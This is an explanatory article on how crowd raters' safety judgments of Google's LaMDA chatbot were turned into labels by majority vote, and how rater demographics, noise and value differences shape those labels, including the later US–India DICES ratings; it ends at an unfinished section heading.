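# Rater demographics and disagreement in Google's safety labels for conversational AI

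## How human ratings become a safety label

A safety label records whether something a chatbot wrote breaks a set of rules about harm. Companies that build chatbots pay or recruit raters to read and judge conversations, then use the resulting labels to train filters and test new models. Raters often disagree, so their answers have to be combined into a single label. Google's work on a chatbot called LaMDA shows this step in unusual detail. In January 2022 Google described how it had made LaMDA's labels. Its researchers later asked much larger and more varied panels to rate hundreds of conversations from the same collection, and released the results in 2023 as a dataset called DICES.

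LaMDA was a family of language models for open-ended conversation. The largest had 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and learned by predicting the next fragment of text across 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web pages. Such text includes plenty that a company would not want its product to repeat. Before any safety training, the model answered "How do we get rid of homeless people?" with "Send them off to war!" In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) found that making the model larger did little for safety on its own, while further training on human judgments, which served as the safety labels, helped a good deal.

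### From guideline to filter

When asked about the best career path for a woman, the model without safety training in the same paper suggested "some sort of nursing", adding that it depended on what she liked. The example below uses invented votes on this reply to show Google's steps for turning ratings into a label.

The process starts with a labeling guideline, the written rules for what counts as unsafe. Google's rules, called safety objectives, covered harm, unjust treatment of groups and misinformation. Raters then see an item, here the chatbot's reply and the conversation before it. For each objective, they answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether the reply violates it. For example, two raters might answer "no" throughout, while a third answers "yes" under unjust treatment because the reply steers women toward a stereotyped job.

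An aggregation rule then turns the several answers into one label. LaMDA used a two-out-of-three vote on each objective, so the nursing reply counts as safe. It enters the training data as a line of text containing the conversation, the reply, the word "unsafe" and a zero, but not the dissenting "yes".

Google then trained LaMDA to predict the final digit from everything before it, so the chatbot could act as its own safety classifier. In use, LaMDA drafts candidate replies and computes how likely each is to get the desired safety rating. It discards any candidate below a threshold, ranks the rest for quality and sends the top one. Google also ran its safety and quality classifiers over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the original training text and trained LaMDA to write like the 800,000 that passed, so the labels affected what it learned to say as well as what it blocked. Because a classifier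 generalizes, a "safe" label on the nursing reply also makes similar replies a little more likely to pass.

### Why raters disagree

The lone "yes" could have come from a mistake, an unclear rule or reply, or a sincere difference in values. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) draw much the same division in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* and look for each kind of disagreement in DICES. They fitted a small set of readable rules to each rater's answers, then compared them with rules fitted to the labels of Google's safety experts.

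Raters make errors when they slip, get tired or misread instructions. Some DICES raters marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot answered safely. The task was to judge the chatbot's reply, so Oesterling and colleagues count these ratings as failures to follow the task rather than opinions about safety.

Ambiguity can come from the rule or from the item being rated. DICES raters disagreed about replies that changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts called these replies safe, but the guideline did not specify whether changing the subject was enough. The rule is also unclear for the nursing reply. Google's objectives prohibit stereotypes that promote hatred or cast a group as inferior. A career suggestion does not explicitly do either, but it arguably falls under the broader heading of unjust impacts related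 to gender. In other cases, the rule is clear but the item lacks information needed to judge it. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which nobody can judge without knowing who wrote it. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) call missing information "impossibility" and treat it as a separate problem because rewriting the instructions will not fix it.

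When raters understand both the reply and the rule but still disagree, they differ in values. In one DICES conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and ringed by an ice wall. The chatbot answered warmly about the wonders of nature and later asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues present the split as a difference in values between generations, but raters might equally have interpreted the guideline differently, since it didn't address changing the subject. Oesterling and colleagues concede that the boundary between these explanations is blurry, because clarifying a rule usually means making a moral choice about what it should forbid.

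Each cause of disagreement needs a different remedy. Developers can reduce error by training raters better or removing careless ones, and they can reduce ambiguity by clarifying the guidelines. When raters disagree because their values differ, any instruction that settles the disagreement takes a side, so the developer has to decide whose judgment the label should reflect.

Telling the sources of disagreement apart takes more than one round of ratings. One method is to ask the same rater the same question again later. A careless answer will often change, while an answer based on a firm view should not. However, a rater who has consistently misunderstood the task will also give steady answers. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of only 56 papers that report such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

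Another method is to ask raters to explain their disagreements. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, raters gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected their errors and set aside cases where they accepted each other's answers as equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. They called most of the remaining disagreements subjective. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites an earlier study by Sandri and colleagues that also found that subjectivity was the main source of disagreement in labels for offensive language. Neither result shows how much of the disagreement among LaMDA's raters was subjective, since they judged a chatbot under a different guideline.

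### What a majority vote does

Majority voting corrects random error well. Suppose each rater makes a mistake on 10% of items, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong only when at least two err on the same item, which happens 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), and adding raters lowers the figure further. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) states that mistakes must be fairly rare and independent of one another for this to work.

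The same arithmetic works against a minority with a sincere objection. If 30% of the rater pool (everyone from whom the raters are drawn) consider a reply unsafe, a random panel of three will label it unsafe by majority vote about 22% of the time. A panel of a hundred will almost never do so. Adding raters makes the label more stable, but it also makes the label less likely to reflect the 30%'s view. When a rule is ambiguous, the vote records whichever reading was more common on the panel, and nobody learns that the rule needs work.

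In each case the classifier receives the same zero. The vote discards the fact that a rater dissented, which is the only fact that might have prompted someone to ask what kind of disagreement it was. Oesterling and colleagues criticize majority voting, the usual way to settle disagreements, for this reason.

### Noise or signal

Majority voting fits an older view in which every item has one correct answer and disagreement measures rater error. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave that view its classic mathematical form. They considered a medical setting where several observers record facts about a patient, all of them make errors, and nobody knows the true answers. Their method starts with a guess at the truth, estimates each observer's error rate against that guess, improves the guess by giving reliable observers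 more weight, and repeats until the estimates stabilize. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, in *Get Another Label?*, later examined when buying several cheap, imperfect labels for each item improves the data.

The assumption of one true answer is often reasonable for a patient's record. It is awkward in safety rating, because Dawid and Skene's procedure assigns a high error rate to a rater whose values differ from the majority's and gives that rater less weight.

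In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) disputed seven "myths" of data labeling, among them that each example has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, that detailed guidelines help and that experts do better. They argued that "disagreement is not noise but signal". Their evidence came from asking crowds what relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. Everyone agreed about a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, but people split over one saying that, with antibiotics in short supply, DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus. The second sentence only hints that antibiotics treat the disease, and the split vote reflected that vagueness. Aroyo and Welty also found that more detailed guidelines removed disagreement without improving quality, because the guidelines pushed people into choices they might not believe in.

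Keeping disagreement risks keeping low-quality ratings too, but Aroyo and Welty screened their workers. They first set aside the least clear sentences, then flagged a worker as low quality only if that person consistently disagreed with the crowd and seldom agreed with any other individual. A minority whose members agree with one another can pass this test, but someone who is the only member of their group in the pool might not.

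Their approach also needs many raters. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that the spread of answers stabilized at around 15 raters per sentence, whereas most labeling projects use three to five per item. Three ratings can be enough to choose a label, but they give very little information about how a population divides.

Aroyo and Welty's experiments concerned what sentences mean, and most of the disagreement they documented came from ambiguity. When Thoppilan and colleagues cited their argument, it was still unclear whether it also applied to moral disagreement about a chatbot. The citation appears in the LaMDA paper's list of limitations, which leaves systematic disagreement rooted in social and cultural norms to future work. Lora Aroyo co-wrote the LaMDA paper and later led the DICES project. Her view has gained support since 2015 but has not replaced the older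 practice. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025, still criticize the field for relying on a single "ground truth" and so treating human disagreement as technical noise.

### Measuring agreement

The share of items on which two raters agree is a poor measure of disagreement when unsafe replies are rare. Artstein describes a task in which about 200 of more than 19,000 words belonged to the category of interest. Two raters who each picked 200 words, with none in common, would still agree on 98% of the text.

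Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often raters differ on the same item. Expected disagreement is how often two ratings would differ if they were unrelated to the item. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

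Suppose two raters judge 100 replies. Each calls 10 of them unsafe, and they differ on 10.

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 85 | 5 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 5 | 5 |

Raw agreement is 90%, but two ratings picked at random would often match anyway because 90% of all the ratings are "safe". The expected disagreement is 2 × 0.10 × 0.90, or 18%, since either of the two ratings could be the "unsafe" one. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.18, or about 0.44. (Krippendorff's exact formula includes a small-sample correction that makes it 0.447.) Alpha is this modest because, as the table shows, the raters agreed on only five of the 15 replies that either of them found unsafe. If each rater had called half the replies unsafe and they had still differed on 10, expected disagreement would have been 50% and alpha 0.80.

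LaMDA's own labels were lopsided in this way. Of 48,348 replies, 41,810 were labeled safe. Two raters who each labeled replies at random in those proportions would agree about 77% of the time.

With more than two raters, alpha pools the comparisons between every pair of raters who judged the same item, and it can still be calculated when some raters skip items. A low alpha can result from careless raters, a vague rule or a real division of opinion, and alpha alone can't distinguish between these causes. A high alpha doesn't guarantee that the labels are right, because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, raters can agree by all misreading an instruction in the same way.

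### Why researchers ask about demographics

If values explain some of the disagreement, the next step is to find out which raters hold which values. Raters' experiences are most likely to matter. Someone whose teachers steered her away from engineering may judge the nursing reply differently from someone who has never encountered such advice. But these experiences are hard to measure, because researchers would need long, intrusive questionnaires and would have to know beforehand which experiences to ask about.

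A project can record age, gender and race with a few questions on a form, and can recruit raters by them. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues state that they use demographics "as proxies for social experiences that are difficult to measure directly". They reason that people who share a background tend to have some experiences in common, and that those experiences shape what they find harmful.

Demographic group is a loose proxy for experience. The category "woman" includes women who never heard such career advice and excludes men who saw a sister receive it. Mixing people with and without the relevant experience tends to shrink the gap between groups, so a small gap, or none, does not show that experience is irrelevant. A large gap shows that something associated with the group matters, but that could be experience, how the project recruited its raters, or how carefully they worked. Oesterling and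 colleagues add that researchers cannot and should not use group patterns to predict an individual's decisions, partly because everyone belongs to several groups, whose patterns may conflict.

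## What Google published about LaMDA's raters

Google's January 2022 paper on LaMDA is the main record of who labeled the model's replies for safety. Thoppilan and colleagues give demographics for two groups, the people who chatted with LaMDA to produce conversations and the raters who judged what it wrote. They also describe the voting rule, give the number of labels and acknowledge some limitations, mostly in an appendix and a discussion near the end. In a blog post from the same month, they described the safety filter but not who the raters were.

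### The people who wrote the conversations

Google collected replies for rating from about 8,000 English conversations between LaMDA and people in the United States, each five to ten exchanges long. In some conversations, people could talk about anything they liked. In others, they had to pick a topic they considered sensitive or try to provoke LaMDA into saying something unsafe.

In the main text, Thoppilan and colleagues call these writers "crowdworkers" and, when discussing the adversarial conversations, "expert analysts". In the appendix, they describe them as a mix of employees, employee volunteers and crowdworkers. The demographic figures cover 106 volunteers and 20 crowdworkers, so most of the writers seem to have been Google staff.

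The demographic figures are rough. The survey was optional, and 86% of volunteers answered it. Google had removed identities for privacy, so anyone who joined several sessions appears several times, and nobody outside Google can tell how many distinct people wrote the conversations. The crowdworkers filled in a slightly different form, which had no nonbinary option and allowed only one ethnicity.

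With those caveats, 56% of the writers were aged 25 to 34 and none were 65 or over. About 91% had a college degree, and 44% had a graduate or professional degree.

The writers' backgrounds matter even though other people did the labeling. A classifier learns from the situations in its training data, and Google told writers to use their own judgment about which topics were sensitive. For instance, a group with nobody over 64 might not think to ask about a scam aimed at pensioners. Thoppilan and colleagues concede that most participants found common problems and missed rarer ones.

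The people who wrote adversarial conversations also judged safety, clicking a thumbs-down button when they saw an unsafe reply. If they saw one in the first five exchanges, they stopped at five; otherwise they could continue for up to ten. A writer who was hard to offend would therefore tend to add more replies to the corpus than one who objected early. Google did not report how often the thumbs-down clicks matched the raters' later labels, which would have been a simple way to compare writers with raters.

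### The people who labeled the replies

Google hired 116 US workers through a vendor to do the labeling. They were older and less educated than the writers, and far fewer of them were White. The table below compares both pools with the US population. The population figures for age, sex and ethnicity come from the Maryland Department of Planning's *2020 Census Profile of General Population and Housing Characteristics*, and those for education from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases New Educational Attainment Data* (2022).

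| | Writers | Raters | US population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | 6% | 11% | 12% |
| Aged 25–34 | 56% | 34% | 17% |
| Aged 35–54 | 34% | 39% | 32% |
| Aged 55–64 | 4% | 11% | 17% |
| Aged 65 or over | 0% | 4% | 22% |
| Female | 37% | 46% | 51% |
| College degree | 91% | 77% | 48% |
| White | 62% | 41% | 71% |
| Black | 13% | 27% | 14% |
| Asian | 22% | 11% | 7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 14% | 15% | 19% |
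| American Indian or Alaska Native | not listed | 13% | 3% |

*Population figures for age and sex cover adults, those for education cover people aged 25 and over, and those for ethnicity cover all ages.*

The raters differed most clearly from the adult population in age. The share of raters aged 25 to 34 was twice that of the adult population, and the share aged 65 or over was about a fifth. Education levels were skewed in the same direction in both pools, though less among the raters.

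Ethnicity is harder to compare, because Google counted a person who chose two ethnicities under both, so the raters' figures add up to 111%. The census percentages in the table are calculated the same way. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Illuminates Racial and Ethnic Composition of the Country* (2021) puts adults at 64.1% White, 12% Black and 1.1% American Indian or Alaska Native when only people who reported a single race are counted. The census also has a separate question on Hispanic origin, whereas Google put it in the same list as race, so some Hispanic raters may not have ticked "White". This doesn't explain why only 41% of raters were White, because people who are White, of one race and not Hispanic make up 57.8% of the population.

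The strangest figure is the 13% of raters who were American Indian or Alaska Native, which is 15 people in a pool of 116. A proportional sample would have had three or four. Thoppilan and colleagues don't explain the difference. The vendor may have sought out raters from this group, or some respondents may have misread the category.

These percentages are shares of raters, not of the ratings that determine the safety labels. Three ratings for each of 48,348 replies makes about 145,000 ratings, or an average of 1,250 per rater. Crowd work is often divided very unevenly, and Google did not publish how many replies each person rated. If a few raters did most of the work, the demographic breakdown of the ratings could be quite different from the one in the table.

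The table also lacks figures for combined attributes. It gives the share of women and the share of Black raters but not the number of Black women, so the size of any intersectional group (one defined by two or more attributes) is unknown. Google published nothing on the raters' politics, religion, income or region. Data on their politics would have been useful because the guideline required raters to object to opinions "likely to incite strong disagreement" and to anything that could be read as a position for or against a party.

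### Two out of three on each objective

A reply scored 1, meaning safe, if at least two of its three raters answered "no" when asked whether it violated each objective. Otherwise it scored 0.

The rule counts votes separately for each objective, so objections under different objectives are not added together. For example, in one published exchange, a user wrote that they felt depressed and asked what to do. LaMDA, after its safety training, suggested watching stand-up comedy, which "makes you laugh and then you will forget about it".

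Suppose Rater A considers this bad medical advice, which Google's guideline places under harm. Rater B thinks it contradicts medical consensus on depression, which belongs under misinformation. Rater C sees no problem. (These votes are invented, as Google did not publish the real ones.)

| | Harm | Unjust impact | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | yes | no | no |
| Rater B | no | no | yes |
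| Rater C | no | no | no |
| "No" votes | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Two of the three raters find the reply unsafe, but it is labeled "safe" because every objective has at least two "no" votes. It would still be labeled "safe" if all three raters found it unsafe, as long as Rater C's objection came under unjust impact.

Raters could also answer "maybe", which has the same effect as "yes" because the rule counts only "no" votes. If two of the three safety raters answer "maybe" under harm, the reply fails even if nobody has called it unsafe. A "maybe" also counted against a reply in Google's quality ratings, where a reply was labelled interesting only if enough of its five raters answered "yes".

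A hypothetical example shows how lenient the rule can be. If each rater independently has a 20% chance of objecting to a reply under each of the three headings, each has a 49% chance of finding it unsafe in some respect (1 − 0.8³). A plain majority vote on whether the reply is unsafe at all would then label it unsafe 48% of the time. Under LaMDA's rule, the chance that at least two raters object under the same heading is 10.4% for each heading, or 28% overall (1 − 0.896³). Real objections are not independent, because a reply that one rater finds harmful is more likely to seem harmful to another, which would narrow the gap between the two methods.

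The size of the effect also depends on what counted as an "individual safety objective". Google's guideline groups 22 specific rules under three headings. If raters' votes had to match on a specific rule, even two objections under the harm heading might not be counted together, for example if one rater cited medical advice and the other cited insensitivity to a tragedy. Google probably counted votes by heading, since its published totals use only the three headings.

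Those totals are 5,570 replies unsafe for harm, 2,560 for bias (the unjust-impact heading) and 1,260 for misinformation, with 41,810 of 48,348 labeled safe. The other 6,538 replies, or 13.5%, were unsafe, in a corpus where many writers were trying to provoke unsafe replies. The three category totals add up to 9,390, so the categories overlap. If Google applied the two-of-three rule to each category, raters agreed on more than one fault in between 24% and 44% of the unsafe replies.

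The totals do not show how many of the 41,810 safe replies drew an objection. A reply that all three raters accepted and one that two of them rejected for different reasons both count as safe. The number of safe replies that drew objections is probably the most useful figure Google could have added for understanding whose judgment the labels reflect. Groups of raters may differ in what they object to as well as in how often they object. If older raters mostly worried about harm and younger ones about bias, the rule would count their objections separately even when they disliked the same reply.

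### How the votes reached the model

LaMDA's safety classifier learned only from the final scores. Its output is a probability, which recovers some of the disagreement that the vote removed, but training on majority labels makes small minorities look smaller and large majorities look larger. If 10% of raters would object to each of a set of replies, all under the same heading, a vote of three would label 2.8% of the replies unsafe. A classifier that had learned the labels perfectly would therefore put the risk at 2.8%. For replies that 90% of raters would reject, it would put the risk at 97%.

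Once the filter has dropped the candidate replies that fall below the safety threshold, LaMDA ranks the rest by quality alone:

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

This formula does not include safety, so a reply that barely clears the safety threshold can outrank one that nobody could object to by being more sensible or more interesting. The choice of threshold therefore matters a lot, but Google did not publish the value. Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that developers could adjust it for different applications.

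The labels also affected LaMDA through its training data, and changing the threshold would not undo that effect. Google used its safety and quality classifiers to cut 2.5 million turns of dialogue to 800,000 for further training, a reduction of 68%. It did not report how many turns failed on safety and how many were just dull or confusing, so it is unknown how much of the cut was due to the raters' safety labels. But any kind of remark that the safety classifier had learned to score poorly would have become rarer in the text that LaMDA imitated.

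The 48,348 labeled replies helped to sort a collection about 50 times as large. Thoppilan and colleagues say that perhaps the most noteworthy aspect of their work is how much they achieved with so little human data. All the labeled data together came to less than 0.001% of the pre-training data. For the same reason, a slant shared by a few dozen raters could affect hundreds of thousands of training examples.

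Google's test of the finished model would not have revealed such a slant. Crowdworkers scored LaMDA's replies to 1,458 turns held back from the adversarial conversations, using the same objectives and the same two-of-three rule. The appendix describes a single labeling task, with a single pool of US raters, for both training and evaluation, so if the raters as a group overlooked some kind of harm in training, they would have overlooked it in the test too. LaMDA did much better on this test than the model without safety training, which is good evidence that it learned what these raters wanted.

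### What Google acknowledged

Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that the crowdworkers "may not be fully reflective of the user base", and give the large number aged 25 to 34 as an example. They attribute this to how they sourced workers, and suggest broader recruiting or "some type of statistical estimation" as remedies. They also state that they "did not examine patterns of disagreement between crowdworkers". For future work, they propose choosing raters who mirror the system's intended users. They say they wrote the objectives for a US context and that these are not universal.

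The age example understates the problem, because the shortage of older raters is proportionally larger than the surplus of younger ones. The LaMDA paper does not mention education in this context or describe the user base, so the census figures above are only a stand-in for that base. LaMDA's eventual users might well have been younger and better educated than the country as a whole, in which case the rater pool would have resembled them more closely than it did the public.

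Thoppilan and colleagues also call the raters "demographically diverse" three times in the main text. This description is in tension with the limitations but doesn't contradict them, because a pool can include many kinds of people without including them in the same proportions as its users. The rater pool was clearly diverse by ethnicity, with Black raters at almost twice their share of the population, but much less diverse by age.

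A diverse pool of raters doesn't guarantee a diverse panel for each reply. Suppose Google assigned each reply to three of the 116 raters at random. About 31 of the raters were Black, but 39% of panels would have had no Black rater. Only about five raters were 65 or over. About 12% of panels would have included one of them, and about 0.4% would have included two, enough to outvote the third rater. If the pool had matched the adult population by age, 12% of panels would have had at least two raters aged 65 or over. This difference matters only if older and younger people judge LaMDA's replies differently, and Google would have had to look at the raters' disagreements to find out.

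To check quality, Google had ten people try early versions of the task on 25 conversations each, and revised the design after their feedback. Four specialists in fairness, user experience and machine learning also judged 100 conversations each and named the objective behind every judgment. Google used their judgments as a reference set for checking the crowdworkers' answers.

Thoppilan and colleagues do not report how often the four specialists agreed, or what happened to raters whose labels differed from the reference set. If Google retrained or removed those raters, it may have screened out some sincere disagreement along with careless work. The check may also have had little effect, since Thoppilan and colleagues write that the complexity of subjective judgments limited their efforts to compare crowdworkers with experts. They published no agreement statistic, such as Krippendorff's alpha,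 for the safety labels, so readers can't judge even the overall level of disagreement.

### The missing votes

Three months before the LaMDA paper appeared, two of its co-authors argued for publishing the kind of data it lacks. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) describe four levels of disclosure. A developer can release only the final label for each item, the split of votes, each rater's answers, or those answers with the rater's demographics. They urge developers to release individual answers, and demographics too where they can do so responsibly. For LaMDA, Google published totals but no labels for individual replies, which is less than the first level. It also published the rater pool's demographics, but no votes to connect them to.

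Their own analysis used the votes to measure how well each rater agreed with the majority label. It used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does. In a dataset on emotions, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label for disgust. In another, on whether a text was positive or negative, White raters agreed with the majority slightly more than Black raters did, with average kappas of 0.42 and 0.37. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not statistically significant.

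The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. The published test also implies about 2,390 raters, more than the 1,481 in the dataset, so its significance level should be read with some caution. Judging whether a text is positive is also a different task from judging whether a chatbot is safe. Prabhakaran and colleagues show that a majority label can fit some groups better than others. This is a reason to run the same check on LaMDA's votes, but it is no basis for guessing the result.

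Google may not have been able to run this analysis. It told both raters and writers that it would de-identify the demographic survey and not release the data outside the company. Google could not tell which writers had taken part more than once, which suggests that their survey answers carried no lasting identifier. If the raters' survey worked the same way, even Google's researchers could not have matched a vote to the rater's age or ethnicity. The privacy promise was reasonable, but Google would have had to design it from the start to allow for this analysis. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a paper on documenting crowdsourced datasets, recommends examining how raters disagree along sociodemographic lines and sharing the results with the dataset's users.

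Individual votes could have shown whether the five or so older raters in this pool objected more often than younger ones, but not how the pool affected LaMDA. To measure that, Google would also have needed labels from a different pool, a second classifier trained on them, and a comparison of the replies that each classifier let through. It reported no such experiment, so the pool's effect on LaMDA was never measured directly. The evidence therefore supports neither a claim that LaMDA had the values of young, college-educated Americans nor a claim that the raters' backgrounds made no difference. The later DICES panels rated some of the same conversations, but they were different people answering a longer list of questions, so their votes cannot substitute for the ones used to train the model.

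## Rating the same LaMDA conversations in the United States and India

Aroyo, Diaz and colleagues ran the first experiment in which new raters judged LaMDA's conversations. LaMDA's original raters had all been in the United States, and the experiment added raters in India. The team presented the work at a 2022 workshop on human evaluation of generative models and posted the paper, *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, in January 2023.

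### Two rounds of rating

The researchers sampled 990 conversations from the LaMDA corpus, covering three levels of how hard the user tried to provoke the chatbot. Raters read each whole conversation, of at most five turns, but judged only the chatbot's last reply. Some of these replies are mild. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human answers, reprints one conversation in which the user says they are fine and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though."

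Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 24 safety questions about each reply. The catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software library, lists them all. Eleven concern harm, eight bias and five misinformation, the same three headings as LaMDA's safety objectives. Separate questions cover financial advice, conspiracy theories and comparing people to animals or other "subhuman" things.

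The first phase used 96 raters from two annotation platforms, some in the US and some in India. About 40 of them judged each conversation, whereas LaMDA's labels were based on three votes. Four months later the researchers repeated the task with 96 raters on the same 990 conversations. Nineteen people took part in both phases, so the researchers could compare raters with themselves as well as with each other.

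### Conversations that split the raters

Raters split nearly in half on about a quarter of the conversations, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. Occasional mistakes cannot explain such even splits. If all 40 raters held the same view and each erred 10% of the time, about four would dissent on a typical conversation, and there would almost never be 15 or more dissenters.

The raters could have been guessing, since the number of heads in 40 coin tosses would fall in that range 92% of the time. The reply could also have been ambiguous, or clear but divisive because people's values differ. The vote totals would look the same in each case.

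Whatever the cause, three votes are too few to label such a conversation reliably, because the result depends heavily on which three people vote. If 15 of 40 raters object to a reply, there is a 31% chance that a majority of three raters drawn at random from the 40 will vote it unsafe. If 25 object, the chance is 69%.

Such conversations may make up less than a quarter of the whole LaMDA corpus, because the researchers chose their sample to cover different levels of provocation rather than to represent the corpus.

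### Counting the differences between two raters

To compare raters, Aroyo, Diaz and colleagues turned each rater's 24 answers about a conversation into a row of 72 zeros and ones. Each question has three entries, one for each possible answer, with a 1 for the answer the rater chose and a 0 for the other two. The distance between two raters is the number of entries in which their rows differ.

Suppose three raters judge LaMDA's suggestion that a depressed user watch stand-up comedy. The table shows invented answers to three of the 24 questions, with entries in the order yes, no, unsure.

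| Question | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes health or safety claims | yes (1 0 0) | no (0 1 0) | no (0 1 0) |
| Contradicts expert consensus | no (0 1 0) | yes (1 0 0) | no (0 1 0) |
| Incites hatred | no (0 1 0) | no (0 1 0) | no (0 1 0) |

Raters A and C disagree on one question. Each has a 1 where the other has a 0, so their rows differ in two entries and the distance is 2. Raters A and B disagree on two questions, so the distance between them is 4. The largest possible distance for a full form is 48, which occurs when two raters disagree on all 24 questions.

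In this example, the two raters who object to the reply are farther apart than an objector and a rater who sees nothing wrong. Raters A and B may share a worry about bad medical advice but have ticked different boxes for it. The distance therefore measures how differently people fill in the form, which is related to, but not the same as, whether they disagree about safety. It also treats "no" and "unsure" as being as far apart as "no" and "yes".

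### Who agreed with whom

By this measure, US raters agreed more with one another than with Indian raters. Women's ratings resembled one another and differed from men's. The difference between the two platforms was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract lists both region and platform as sources of significant differences.

The natural reading of the US result is that people in the two countries have different ideas of what is unsafe. But the same pattern can arise without any difference in opinion. Suppose everyone in both countries thinks the right answer to some question is "no", and US raters tick "yes" by mistake 2% of the time while Indian raters do so 10% of the time. (These rates are invented, and the example would work equally well with the countries swapped.)

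| Pair of raters | Chance that they differ |
|---|---|
| Two US raters | 3.9% |
| One US and one Indian rater | 11.6% |
| Two Indian raters | 18.0% |

US raters in this example agree with one another far more than with Indian raters, but only because they make fewer mistakes. If the two countries held different views and their raters were equally careful, Indian raters would also agree with one another more than with US raters, and the last row shows that they don't. Agreement among US raters is therefore only half of the evidence needed to show a difference between countries. The same applies to agreement among women as evidence of a gender difference.

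Sincere differences in strictness can also have this effect. Members of a group that rarely answers "yes" have few chances to disagree with each other, and the distance measure, unlike Krippendorff's alpha, does not correct for this.

### Raters who contradicted themselves

The 19 people who took part in both phases give some idea of how much of the difference in ratings is noise. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

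These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many questions each person answered twice. They must refer to individual questions, since there were only 990 conversations. The released data contain 72,104 sets of answers, or about 375 per rater in each phase. If the researchers assigned conversations at random, an average returning rater would have rated about 140 of them twice and answered about 3,400 questions a second time. For such a rater, ten contradictions would be only 0.3% of the repeated answers. The rater with 3,199 contradictions changed at least 13% of their repeated answers, since even someone who judged all 990 conversations in both phases would have repeated only 23,760.

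A careless rater can also have a low count. Most of the 24 questions don't apply to most replies, and a rater who clicked "no" every time without reading would never contradict themselves. A contradiction may not be an error, because people can change their minds in four months or come to understand the form better.

Still, this kind of inconsistency limits what a comparison between people can show. If a rater changes 5% of their answers on a second try, their two rows will differ by an average of 2.4 entries per conversation (24 × 0.05 × 2). Two people with identical views and the same inconsistency would also differ by an average of 2.4 entries, so a distance of 3 between US and Indian raters would be mostly noise. Only the distance beyond 2.4 could reflect a difference between the people, and only the distance beyond what is usual for two people from the same country could reflect a difference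 between the countries.

*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) makes the same argument about people scoring images of events. When five annotators each rescored 60 images, their new scores correlated at 0.79 on average with their old ones, compared with 0.67 between different annotators. Much of the variation between annotators therefore also appeared when the same person scored the images twice.

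People can often change their answers even within a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of chatbot responses and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. This rose to 74% when they had first rated one response much better, and fell to 59% when they had rated it slightly better. Choosing a favorite is a different task from checking a reply against rules, but weak opinions are probably less stable in both, and many raters are likely to have weak opinions about a conversation that splits 40 of them evenly.

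Not all labeling is this noisy. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) presents a statistical model that separates the difficulty of an item, the stable tendencies of each rater and random error. In its case study, raters' stable tendencies and consistent patterns of agreement with particular colleagues explained the disagreement better than unclear items or random noise did. The mix of causes evidently varies from task to task, so a study of safety ratings has to measure its own baseline level of random noise. Nineteen returning raters, one of them extremely erratic, are a small group for measuring it.

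### What else differs between the countries

Suppose the gap between US and Indian raters is well above the noise. It could still have causes other than national differences in values.

Language may explain some of the disagreement between raters in the two countries. All the conversations were in English, and many depend on tone. "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though" could be considerate or sulky, and a rater who learned English as a second language might hear it differently from one who grew up with it. Their ratings would then differ because they understood the sentence differently, not because they disagreed about what is safe.

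A platform may also recruit people with more education in one country than in the other, or train them differently. Workers who have spent months on content moderation may apply rules more strictly than newcomers. The lack of a significant gap between platforms is mildly reassuring, but dividing the 96 raters in each phase by platform and country leaves small groups, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

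A better test would compare US and Indian raters who had the same training, platform and native language. The demographic form that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues later published with DICES includes a question about native language. But TensorFlow's catalogue lists no column for native language or platform in the released data, so outside researchers can compare the two countries but can't separate the effect of country from the effects of language and platform.

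The raw gap between the US and Indian ratings is a fair guide to how a company's labels would change if it moved its labeling from the US to India, because the move would also change its raters' language background, recruitment and training. Anyone who wants to say that Indians and Americans have different standards of safety needs to rule out these other causes first.

### How the ratings became DICES-990

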